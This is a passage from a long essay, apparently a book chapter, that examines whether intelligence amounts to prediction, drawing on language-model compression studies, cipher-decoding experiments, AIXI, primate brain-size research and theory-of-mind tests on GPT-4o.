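A language model outputs its probabilities directly, so nobody has to infer them from guesses or bets. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8. If a model assigned these probabilities to the three tokens of a short text, its total loss would be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A worse model that assigned 1/8 to each token would have a total loss of 9 bits.

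Arithmetic coding, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, can turn these bits into the actual length of a computer file. The coder divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to the token that came, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and repeats this for each later token. In the example, the piece shrinks to 1/2 of the line, then 1/8, then 1/64. Picking out 1/64 of the line takes six successive choices between a left half and a right half, each recorded as one binary digit.

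A receiver with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions and checking which piece contains the number at each stage. The receiver plays the part of Shannon's twin. In less tidy cases the code may be a digit or two longer than the log loss, but this is the total excess for the whole text, regardless of its length.

Pretraining a language model also builds a compressor, because it lowers the model's average log loss. A compressor can likewise be used as a predictor, since encoding one continuation in fewer bits than another in effect treats it as more probable. Delétang and colleagues used this fact to turn gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, into a generator. Gzip works largely by finding repeated strings, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. The mathematical equivalence of prediction and compression does not show that intelligence is equivalent to either of them,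 which needs a separate argument.

### Why predicting text might require understanding

Agüera y Arcas uses a sentence about a bowling ball to show that predicting words can require knowledge of the world. In his eighth chapter, published by Antikythera, someone has dropped a bowling ball on a violin and "had to get it repaired". English grammar doesn't settle what "it" refers to, but a Spanish translator has to decide, because the ball is feminine, the violin is masculine, and the ending of the verb phrase depends on which is meant. Anyone who knows that a bowling ball can break a violin will choose the masculine form, and Google Translate also produces it. He also suggests a version without translation, in which the customer arrives at the repair shop and pulls out "my poor mangled", and the next word has to be predicted.

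The sentence resembles a Winograd schema, a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque introduced in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. In a well-known example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Both versions contain the same two nouns in the same places, so a machine cannot pass by always choosing the same one.

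By 2019 language models had beaten the challenge. Some researchers concluded that the test was flawed, but Agüera y Arcas thinks that it was sound, that models beat it at roughly the time general AI arrived, and that critics have been moving the goalposts since. His own example is easier than a proper schema, because it has no paired version in which the bowling ball needs the repair. A model could choose the violin merely because people write more often about repairing violins than about repairing bowling balls. Even with well-made pairs, success shows only that a model can resolve one kind of ambiguity, and people mean much more than that by intelligence.

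Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, illustrated the argument with an imaginary detective novel in March 2023. He was talking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the novel has a complicated plot, and on the last page the detective gathers everyone together to name the criminal. The model has to predict the name, and to do so reliably it would have to follow the clues.

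Sutskever concluded that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text. He described text as "a projection of the world" (also reported in NVIDIA's *AI Opener*, 2023). He argued that a network that compresses text very well must recover something of the process that produced it.

In a Stanford talk the same year, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever also suggested that artificial neurons may not be very different from biological ones, so a large network that guesses words very well may be doing something like what people do when they speak. This assumption makes his case more plausible to anyone who accepts it, but it also makes the case depend on more than prediction. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, calls a similar inference from neurons to abilities "extraordinarily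 dubious". Sutskever also did not think pretraining would be enough on its own. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, that next-token prediction might surpass human performance but that general AI would probably take a somewhat different form.

### Do better compressors do better on tests?

If Sutskever is right, models that compress text better should also be more capable. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea of using compression to test intelligence to a 1999 proposal by Mahoney and to the Hutter Prize, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set up in 2006 to reward better compression of Wikipedia.

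Delétang, Hutter and colleagues tested how well language models compress text, images and audio. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A far smaller model trained only on Wikipedia text compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the photographs. Chinchilla had evidently learned ways of finding patterns that carry over from text to other data. This does not mean it could understand what the speakers were saying, since a compressor can exploit regularities in a sound wave without identifying any words.

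These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but its parameters take up about 14 gigabytes. With those included, the compressed file was 14 times as large as the original. Leaving out the model's size is reasonable if people use the same model on enormous amounts of text. It matters more if the results are supposed to show that the model has found a short explanation of the data, because a model that large can also hold a great deal of memorised text.

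Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better are also more able. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematical papers, chosen to be too new for the models to have trained on. They then compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits almost always scored higher, and the relationship was close to linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area.

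This is strong evidence that predicting text and passing tests improve together in pretrained models, but weaker evidence that they are the same thing. Larger models trained on more data get better at both, which could happen even if the two were different abilities. Huang and colleagues also used benchmark averages to stand for intelligence, and concentrated on base models, which have only been pretrained. They explain that a model fine-tuned for dialogue is no longer a general-purpose compressor. Such a model may well be more useful to its users, even though it has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

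A later paper, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), covers more programming languages and tasks, with a new set of code from GitHub, and finds that the relationship between compression and ability is logarithmic rather than linear. Equal reductions in bits therefore do not bring equal gains in ability. By 2026, according to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, researchers were using compression to evaluate models and to select training data. Neither use requires a linear relationship, as long as compression tracks ability well enough to be helpful.

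The prediction thesis is harder to defend when a language model is compared with Shannon's subject. *LLMZip* (2023) used LLaMA-7B, a small early model from Meta, to predict a megabyte of text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to the 27 symbols Shannon used. The model needed 0.709 bits per character.

| What the predictor knows | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all 27 symbols equally likely | 4.76 |
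| How common each symbol is | 4.03 |
| The previous letter | 3.32 |
| The previous two letters | about 3.1 |
| Shannon's bounds, from readers who knew 100 letters | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, with a longer stretch of earlier text | 0.709 |

Shannon's upper figure is also roughly the number of bits per letter needed to send the text to the twin as a list of guess counts. By that standard, LLaMA-7B predicted English much better than the person did. The comparison was uneven, since the texts were different, the model saw more context, and its training data included Wikipedia. Still, few people would say that LLaMA-7B was more intelligent than an educated adult. A defender of the thesis can again reply that the range of predictions matters, since adults also predict where a ball will land or how a friend will react, but that concedes that a lower log loss on text is not enough to show greater intelligence.

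### From perfect prediction to good prediction

The detective novel example, like the older idea of AI-completeness, shows at most what a *perfect* predictor would need. Researchers judge real models by their average performance, which the difficult cases may barely affect.

Predicting common phrases slightly better can reduce a model's log loss more than learning to solve a mystery. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard inference, and a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5. If it learns to make the inference and raises the probability to 1, it lowers its loss on that token by one bit, or by 0.0001 bits per token on average. If it instead learns only to raise the probability of one ordinary token in ten from 0.50 to 0.51, it lowers its average loss by about 0.0029 bits per token, almost 29 times as much.

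The saving is even smaller for the novel itself. If there are six equally likely suspects, naming the right one saves about 2.6 bits, or 0.000026 bits per token in a book of 100,000 tokens. A model might get part of that saving without following the clues, by learning that the murderer in such books is rarely the obvious suspect, or from a plot summary in its training data.

Agüera y Arcas argues in his introduction, published by Antikythera, that hard cases come up often. If they didn't, he says, we could let software complete all our emails, and there would be no point in sending them. But a word can be hard to predict without requiring any inference. If a friend writes that she will meet you at the station at 6.40, no amount of intelligence would have let you predict the 40. Some of the remaining bits of uncertainty in English come from details like this, and even an ideal predictor can't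 eliminate them.

A better defence relies on scale. Once a model has learned the common phrases, most further improvement has to come from harder material. Even if only one token in 10,000 requires a hard inference, ten trillion tokens of training text would contain a billion such inferences, so training could well teach a model to make them. The arithmetic shows that a low average loss cannot be used to determine whether a model has understanding, but it does not show that good predictors lack it. To find out, researchers have to test the difficult cases separately.

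### Embers of Autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for tasks on which a model's training in next-token prediction ("autoregression") would hurt its performance. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Moving every letter back by the same number recovers the message. This procedure is the same whether the message is likely or absurd, so someone who follows it should do equally well on both.

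The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and still less probable versions by shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the encoded messages when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a sample of single-token words correctly, so poor spelling does not explain its errors.

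GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. People on the internet often use a shift of 13 places to hide spoilers, but they rarely use 12. GPT-4 correctly recovered a sentence saying that something "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the effect of the answer's probability. The probability of an answer, given the coded message, is proportional to how well the message fits the answer multiplied by how common the answer is. If the model knows the cipher perfectly, only one answer fits, so how common it is makes no difference. But suppose the model is unsure of some letters, and the correct sentence fits the code ten times better than a wrong sentence that is 100 times more common in English. The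 odds then favour the wrong sentence by ten to one.

People have a version of this bias too, which is why proofreaders overlook misprints. A person can largely avoid it by working through the message one letter at a time with a pencil. McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable cases are harder for language models than probable ones, not that models are incapable of such tasks. They note that asking a model to work step by step can improve its accuracy considerably.

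Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to do this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did much better than earlier models but was still affected by probability. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, though it used far more tokens on this than on ordinary acronyms. It sorted words equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word in the list began with "i", it did substantially worse in reverse.

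*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a different set of cipher tests. In one, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had to decode two nonsense words, "udnler coptzh", by moving each letter back three places. It described the method correctly and decoded the second word correctly, but it decoded the first as "ranker", a real English word, instead of "rakibo". A single example proves little, but this is the kind of mistake that McCoy and colleagues would predict.

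It is unclear how far the effect persists in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which solve much harder problems than o1 could. A model that writes and runs a short program to decode the message should avoid the effect altogether, and McCoy and colleagues suggest using such tools.

These results do not refute the prediction thesis, because the best continuation of a correctly posed cipher problem is the right answer, so a wrong answer is also a bad prediction. They do count against inferring understanding from good average prediction, since GPT-4 could predict ordinary text extremely well and still fail to apply a simple rule when the answer was unusual. They also complicate Scott Alexander's distinction between a model's training and its thinking, because the training can affect how the model performs unrelated tasks.

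### The ideal predictor and the ideal agent

To set aside the flaws of real models, we can imagine a predictor with unlimited computing power. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described one that combines every predictor that could be written as a computer program. It gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, weight shifts from programs that predict them badly to programs that predict them well.

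Delétang and colleagues give a guarantee that, on any sequence of data, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most L bits more than any program of length L. If a 1,000-bit program captures the pattern in a million symbols, Solomonoff's predictor, which starts with no knowledge of the pattern, will do worse by at most 1,000 bits in total, or 0.001 bits per symbol. But no computer can calculate its predictions exactly, because that would require knowing what every possible program eventually does.

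Solomonoff's predictor is close to the best possible for anything that follows computable rules, but it only assigns probabilities. Around 2000 Hutter designed AIXI, an ideal agent that uses the same weighting of programs but also receives rewards and chooses actions. AIXI calculates the total reward it should expect from each possible course of action, under all the programs that fit its experience, and takes the first step of the best course. Since each action may lead to different observations, it also has to plan how it would respond to them. No computer can run either one exactly.

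For example, suppose that only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives the shorter one a probability of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. If the shorter program is correct, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. If the longer one is correct, going left earns nothing and going right earns 10. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 2 for right, so AIXI goes right. If the reward of 10 falls to 3, the probabilities stay the same, but the expected reward for going right drops to 0.6, so AIXI goes left.

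This design fits Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Huang and colleagues quote in their study of compression: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On this definition, a perfect predictor with no goals would not be intelligent. Agüera y Arcas could answer that prediction, in his wide sense, includes an agent's predictions of its own actions. But AIXI ranks its actions by expected reward, and it will take one that nobody would have predicted if that reward is high enough.

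## Predators, rivals and partners: the argument from social life

Animals, unlike the letters in Shannon's passages, often change what they do to avoid being predicted. A rabbit swerves because a wolf is chasing it, and the wolf has to allow for the swerve. Agüera y Arcas thinks such encounters gave rise to minds, writing in *Cybernetics*, the chapter available online at Antikythera, that "minds arise when modeling other minds becomes important".

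He traces the need to two events in evolution. Sexual reproduction probably began about two billion years ago, and an organism that reproduces sexually has to recognise its own kind and usually has to tell males from females. Hunting became common about 539 million years ago, in the Cambrian period. Prey runs away, unlike the food molecules that a bacterium follows. An animal that can predict another predictor has an advantage in both mating and hunting.

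### The bat and the moth

A bat closing in on a moth predicts its flight much as Wiener's machine was meant to predict an aircraft's. The moth flies more slowly and has a much smaller brain, so the bat could anticipate any coherent plan the moth might make, but the moth flutters at random. The randomness probably comes from the instability of its wings and from noise in its nerve cells, which never fire at perfectly regular times. Startled cockroaches escape in a similar way.

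Agüera y Arcas calls randomness the "low road" to being unpredictable. The "high road" is to become smarter than the predictor and predict its predictions. In a later chapter, Antikythera's *Other Minds*, he adds that learning also makes an animal harder to predict, because learning from its own experience gives it internal states that a stranger cannot see.

### Matching pennies

The game of matching pennies shows how much each strategy is worth. Ann and Ben each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. If the coins match, Ben pays Ann 1. If they differ, Ann pays Ben 1.

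Suppose Ben plays heads 60% of the time, in no particular order. If Ann knows this, she should play heads every time. She then wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, so she gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round on average. More generally, if Ben plays heads with probability p and Ann independently plays heads with probability q, her average gain is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). When p is 0.5, the first factor is zero, so her average gain is zero whatever she does.

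Playing heads half the time does not protect Ben unless the order is also random:

| How Ben plays | Ann's best play | Ann's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 60% of the time, in random order | Always heads | 0.2 |
| Heads and tails alternately | The opposite of Ben's last coin | 1 |
| The opposite of Ann's last coin, expecting her to repeat it | Switch every round | 1 |
| A fair coin | Anything | 0 |

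When Ben plays the opposite of Ann's last coin, he is predicting her, and he loses because she has predicted his prediction. If he realises that she will switch, he can start winning again, until she works out what he is doing. Each further level of reasoning can beat the one before, so the outguessing ends only when a player chooses by tossing a fair coin.

A small advantage in prediction can win a lot in this game. Knowing that Ben favours heads by 60 to 40 reduces Ann's average log loss only from 1 bit a round to about 0.97, but it earns her an average of a fifth of the stake each round. Natural selection would therefore plausibly favour slightly better predictors of rivals or prey.

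But a fair coin only protects Ben from being exploited. If Ann plays heads every time, he could win every round by playing tails, while the coin only lets him break even on average. If both players randomise perfectly, neither can gain by trying to predict the other. Predicting an opponent helps only when the opponent is bad at being random or has needs that make it partly predictable. Most animals fit that description, since even a moth eventually has to get to its food.

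Partners, unlike rivals, need to be able to predict each other. Two people who want to meet, for example, should not choose the place by tossing coins. Agüera y Arcas argues that even a partner should not be *perfectly* predictable, because when people think together, each supplies something the others lack, and someone whose every contribution the others could foresee would be superfluous. This is reasonable for ideas but not for all cooperation. The same chapter describes a rowing crew whose eight members are all needed, even though they row best when each can anticipate the others' strokes.

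### From other minds to one's own

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists often test it in children with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. Children tend to name the box, where the marble really is, until some point between two and a half and four years old. To answer correctly, a child has to keep Sally's mistaken belief about the marble separate from what the child knows.

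Agüera y Arcas also attributes theory of mind to *Portia*, a jumping spider about a centimetre long that hunts other spiders. It plucks its victim's web to imitate a trapped insect, and it may move when the wind blows so that the victim does not notice its steps. He reasons that any animal that deceives must have some theory of mind. But *Portia* learns by trial and error which signals work on which species. It may need to know only that a certain rhythm brings the victim closer, not what the victim believes. Agüera y Arcas concedes in a note that the spider may have social competence without comprehension.

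If Ben is predicting Ann, Ann's model of Ben has to include his model of her. A boxer who feints with his left must have some idea of which punch his opponent expects. To form this idea, he has to represent himself as someone else sees him. He can then use that representation when he is alone to ask what he is likely to do or how he will feel about it later. On this view, the self is a model that people first built for dealing with others. Agüera y Arcas takes a step toward this view by treating the single, indivisible self as part of the everyday theory people use to predict one another. He compares that theory to Newton's physics, which is approximately true but extremely useful.

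His own account of the bacterium makes it hard to accept this for every kind of self-model, because the bacterium's model includes its own internal state and would need to even if the bacterium lived alone. Social life could still explain a more elaborate self-model that covers a person's reputation, character and apparent motives. To show that people first acquired that model for use on others, a psychologist would need evidence about which use comes earlier in children or in evolution. The logic of feints and bluffs can't establish that order.

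### The runaway growth of brains

In the 1970s the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey spent a few months at Dian Fossey's gorilla research station in Rwanda. The gorillas had plenty of food and few predators, and seemed to do little but eat, sleep and play. Humphrey wondered why animals with such easy lives had such large brains. In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976) he proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together. He argued that great apes and humans depend on practical knowledge, including knowledge of food and technique, which the young can acquire only in a stable community, and that it takes intelligence to keep a community stable.

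In 1992 the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar tested a related idea, that primates evolved large brains to manage complicated social lives. He compared the neocortex ratio, which is the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain, across 38 genera of primates. Genera that lived in larger groups had higher ratios, but the share of fruit in the diet was unrelated to the ratio. This became the main evidence for the idea, which is known as the social brain hypothesis.

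Agüera y Arcas uses arithmetic to explain why social life might require such a large brain. A pupil with twenty classmates has twenty relationships to keep track of. Each classmate also has relationships with the other nineteen and with the pupil, which makes 20 × 20 = 400. Including what each classmate thinks about each of those relationships would bring the number to 8,000. Nobody stores all of these separately, and a few generalisations ("the football players stick together") can replace many of them. But even a simplified version grows quickly with the size of the group.

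He then describes a feedback loop:

1. An animal with a slightly larger brain than its companions predicts them better and leaves slightly more offspring.
2. The offspring inherit the larger brain, which makes them harder for others to predict.
3. The others now need larger brains merely to predict their companions as well as before, so the advantage goes again to whoever has the largest.

The loop explains how brains could grow even if the forest never changed, but not why they stop growing or why gorillas did not end up with brains like ours. One obvious limit is the energy that brain tissue needs. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy in adults and about 66% at its peak in childhood (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*). A species therefore needs both a use for a larger brain and enough food to fuel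 it.

### Leaves, fruit and company

Dunbar's result has not held up consistently in larger samples. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 species, controlling for body size and how closely the species are related. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Group size, social system and mating system did not explain the differences in brain size.

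DeCasien began the project after noticing that one earlier study had found the largest brains in monogamous species and another had found them in species where both sexes have several mates. According to *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, researchers had presented both findings as support for the social brain hypothesis. Fruit could favour large brains in two ways. Finding and opening it may take intelligence, because it grows in scattered places at particular times and often has a tough skin. It also provides more energy than leaves. Only the first explains what the extra brain is for. If fruit just supplies the energy for a larger brain, social life could still be the reason to have one.

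Shultz and Dunbar (2022) replied in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* that researchers have been asking two different questions. They reviewed 44 published analyses and sorted them by how they measured the brain. Social measures were associated with the neocortex ratio in all six studies that tested it, but with brain size relative to body size in only seven of fifteen. Leaf-eating was associated with a small relative brain size in six of seven studies.

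Suppose two species both have 100-gram brains, but one weighs 5 kilograms and the other 20. Shultz and Dunbar would say that the two have similar capacity for processing information, but the smaller animal spends a larger share of its energy on its brain. On that view, a study that adjusts for body size mostly measures this energy burden, so it is unsurprising that diet predicts brain size well. Shultz and Dunbar also call DeCasien's diet data "problematic" and use a different set.

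The distinction is sensible and explains much of the disagreement. But many of the studies reuse the same few measurements of primate brains, as Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) point out in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, so the six positive results count for less than six independent confirmations. Shultz and Dunbar themselves advise caution for this reason, and because researchers may have left negative results unreported.

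Other recent work finds a role for both factors. Grabowski and colleagues studied 128 species using a statistical model in which brains adapt slowly to a new way of life. Body size alone accounted for about 80% of the variation in brain size, and adding diet, mating system and group size raised this to 87%. Species that switched to eating leaves tended towards smaller brains, perhaps because digesting leaves requires a large stomach. Among species that do not mainly eat leaves, over the 73 million years of primate history, a lineage in which both sexes have several mates would end up with a brain about three times as large as a lineage in which males range over the territories of scattered females.

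This supports the idea that complicated mating arrangements favour large brains, but not that larger groups do. In the same model, doubling group size was associated with a 2.7% smaller brain over the whole period, an effect that seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. We would expect the opposite from Agüera y Arcas's classroom arithmetic, in which the load rises steeply with the number of companions.

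*Why big brains?* (2021) likewise finds diet to be the most consistent predictor in primates, with some support for social factors, while in carnivores the evidence favours ecology. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) uses the distance a species travels each day to indicate how hard it is to find food, and its population density to indicate how demanding its social life is. The two measures had similar effects on the size of the frontal pole, but density had no statistically significant effect on the size of a neighbouring region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Different pressures may have enlarged different parts of the brain, in which case no single cause explains the size of the whole.

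### The human case

Dunbar extended his line from other primates to humans and got a natural group size of about 150, now known as Dunbar's number. Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the exercise with more data and several statistical methods. Their preferred analysis gave an average of 69 people, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 292. Other analyses gave averages from 16 to 109, and one interval ran up to 520. Most of these intervals include 150, so the data do not rule it out, but the intervals are too wide to show whether natural human groups are the size of a family or a village. This undermines the number more than the hypothesis, because brain size could be related to group size among primates in general and still be useless for predicting the group size of a single unusual species.

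Comparisons between species also leave the direction of cause uncertain, because brains that grew for some other reason might have allowed primates to live in larger groups. To avoid this problem, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a mathematical model of how a female divides her energy between brain, body and reproduction as she grows up. Her brain gives her skills, which she uses to get energy. She faces some challenges alone, some with a partner, some against another individual, and some with a partner against another pair. The researchers then looked for the mixture of challenges that would make brains and bodies evolve to human size.

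In the model reported in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), the best-fitting mixture of challenges was 60% environmental, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. It included no competition between individuals, which is the kind closest to the rivalry in matching pennies. These percentages are shares of the challenges people faced, not of brain growth. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Brains grew when the environment became harder and when skilled individuals could go on learning useful things, as they might in a culture that accumulates knowledge.

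These results count against a runaway competition to outwit others, but the model leaves out some of what individuals would compete for. Its females reproduce without males, so there is no competition for mates, and its skills are useful only for obtaining energy. Agüera y Arcas lists finding a mate, building coalitions and gaining prestige among the main rewards of theory of mind. Culture is also social, though learning from others differs from outwitting them.

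González-Forero and Gómez-Robles go further and conclude that in this model the large human brain is a by-product of selection for fertility. This conclusion follows largely from the model's assumptions. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles, so selection cannot act on the brain directly. They acknowledge this and call their answer relatively uncertain until other models have been compared with it.

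### What shaped intelligence and what it consists in

Social life was probably one of several pressures that enlarged primate brains, but its share in the human case is unknown. Even if future work fully confirmed Dunbar's account, it would show only that the need to predict companions shaped human intelligence, not that intelligence consists in predicting them.

Agüera y Arcas draws the stronger conclusion. "In a sense," he writes, "theory of mind *is* mind." Yet people do many intelligent things that involve no other mind. A hiker who loses the path may follow a stream downhill because she remembers that it runs past her village. She may have learned about streams from other people, but she doesn't need to model anyone's mind to follow one. Agüera y Arcas himself gives another example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He says it does not model its opponent's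 psychology, because the best move depends only on the board and the rules. He would reply that AlphaGo is too narrow to count as a mind, but it still plans very well against a rival without any theory of mind.

Octopuses are a harder case, because they are clever in many ways and mostly live alone. Agüera y Arcas argues that an octopus has to predict both its predators and its prey, because it has no armour and eats almost anything. He also speculates that its eight arms, which hold about three fifths of its neurons, evolved to predict each other. The first explanation is plausible, but it broadens the social hypothesis to cover living among other animals of any kind, which nearly every animal does, and the second broadens it to cover any brain with several parts.

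He applies the same argument to the human brain, suggesting that small patches of cortex form a colony whose members model one another. If so, the hiker's thoughts would be social after all, because parts of her own brain would be interacting. In support, he cites an experiment in which surgeons rerouted the optic nerves of baby ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and the animals still learned to see. This is good evidence that different patches of cortex can do similar work, but not that one patch attributes beliefs to another. Predicting a neighbour's signals requires no more theory of mind than Wiener's circuit had.

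Shultz and Dunbar's own results also fit the weaker conclusion better. Among primates, the groups of species that use tools, innovate and extract food skilfully also tend to deceive, form coalitions and learn socially. Shultz and Dunbar infer that primates have a largely general ability to solve problems, which social life may have favoured first and which primates then used for foraging. DeCasien suggests that in humans technical skill may have come first. In either case, the ability that evolved serves both social life and foraging, and predicting companions is one of its uses.

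## Machines that predict other agents

If animals became intelligent partly by predicting one another, we might expect a machine trained to predict people's words to understand people. Some researchers test this by giving language models the false-belief tests that psychologists designed for children. Others make learning programs compete in games where a program does better if it can predict what its opponent will do.

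### A tin of buttons

In Sally's test, someone moves her marble while she is away. Another common false-belief test uses a misleading label. Suppose a tin labelled "biscuits" is full of buttons. Priya has never seen the tin before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. A researcher gives a language model this story and two sentences to complete, "The tin is full of" and "Priya thinks the tin is full of". The correct answers are "buttons" and "biscuits".

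But a model could pass by using a shortcut. If it was trained on many such stories, it may have learned that the word on the label usually comes after "thinks". Small changes to the story can expose this. If the buttons are in a clear glass jar, Priya can see them, so the label no longer misleads her. If she can't read, she can't learn anything from the label. A model that still answers "biscuits" has probably matched a familiar pattern instead of working out what Priya believes.

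Michal Kosinski reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) that language models can solve theory-of-mind tests. Tomer Ullman's earlier paper, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), states the opposite finding in its title. Cuzzolin reviews this literature in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (2026) and concludes that most authors are sceptical.

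The two results are compatible, because a model can do well on the standard stories and still fail easily on a new version. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a model that gets the glass jar wrong may have missed the word "glass" or failed to connect it with what Priya can see. In either case the mistake is about what she can see, and the model might still reason correctly about her beliefs if it were told what she had seen.

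### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem of shortcuts. They argue that a theory of mind should be a single model of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Someone who has such a model should be able to apply it in any setting and use it to infer beliefs and desires from actions.

In their first task, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what each container holds, which may be false, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and asked which container Jason would open. They took the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket" as its prediction.

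Jason should cross the room to the basket only if he believes the box holds only a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something he likes. This is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, and of the simple rules tested, its answers matched most closely the one that takes beliefs, desires and effort into account, as a person would.

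They then changed the setting to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every case matches one of the fruit cases, with the later film in place of the distant basket. A model with one general theory should give matching answers in both settings, but GPT-4o often did not:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings | 95% interval |
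|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

GPT-4o's answers were also inconsistent within a single setting. Suppose it is told that Jason has walked to the basket, and it answers that he likes both fruits and thinks there are apples in the box. Someone with those beliefs and desires should open the box, so the answer does not explain the walk. Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o's inferences back to it and asked what the person would do. The action it predicted was often not the one the inferences were supposed to explain.

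Some of the disagreement between settings may be reasonable. Many people would walk 50 steps for a fruit they like but would not wait an extra 85 minutes for a film. The researchers expected correlations close to 1 and did not use human consistency as the standard, so we can't tell how much of the gap people would also show. The correlation of 0.18 for desires is harder to explain this way, because walking to the basket and waiting for the later film should both reveal a preference.

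The study's definition is also open to dispute. Cuzzolin describes a rival account, simulation theory, according to which people predict others by imagining themselves in the same position. Someone who did this would not need a general theory of minds, but she would still be making a mistake if she explained Jason's walk by beliefs that she thought would have kept him by the box.

The more serious limitation is that the researchers tested only one model, GPT-4o, in November 2024. *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the same work, so the two papers are not independent results. GPT-4o answered without the long reasoning that later models are trained to do. If newer models gave the same results, that would show that a system can predict people well in familiar situations without a general model of minds.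 If they gave consistent answers, we would need to find out whether more training on prediction or the later reinforcement learning was responsible.

### Stating a prediction and using it

A false-belief test measures only whether a model can state what someone thinks or will do. Researchers call this ability literal theory of mind, and they call the ability to act well on such knowledge functional theory of mind. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues discuss the gap between the two in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

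The game of matching pennies shows that a model can predict another agent well and still fail to use the prediction. Suppose a language model takes Ann's place, winning when the pennies match, and plays against Ben, who favours heads. The model might describe Ben's habit correctly in every round but still show heads only half the time, and so gain nothing from knowing it. If it always showed heads, it would profit, though its prediction of Ben would be no better.

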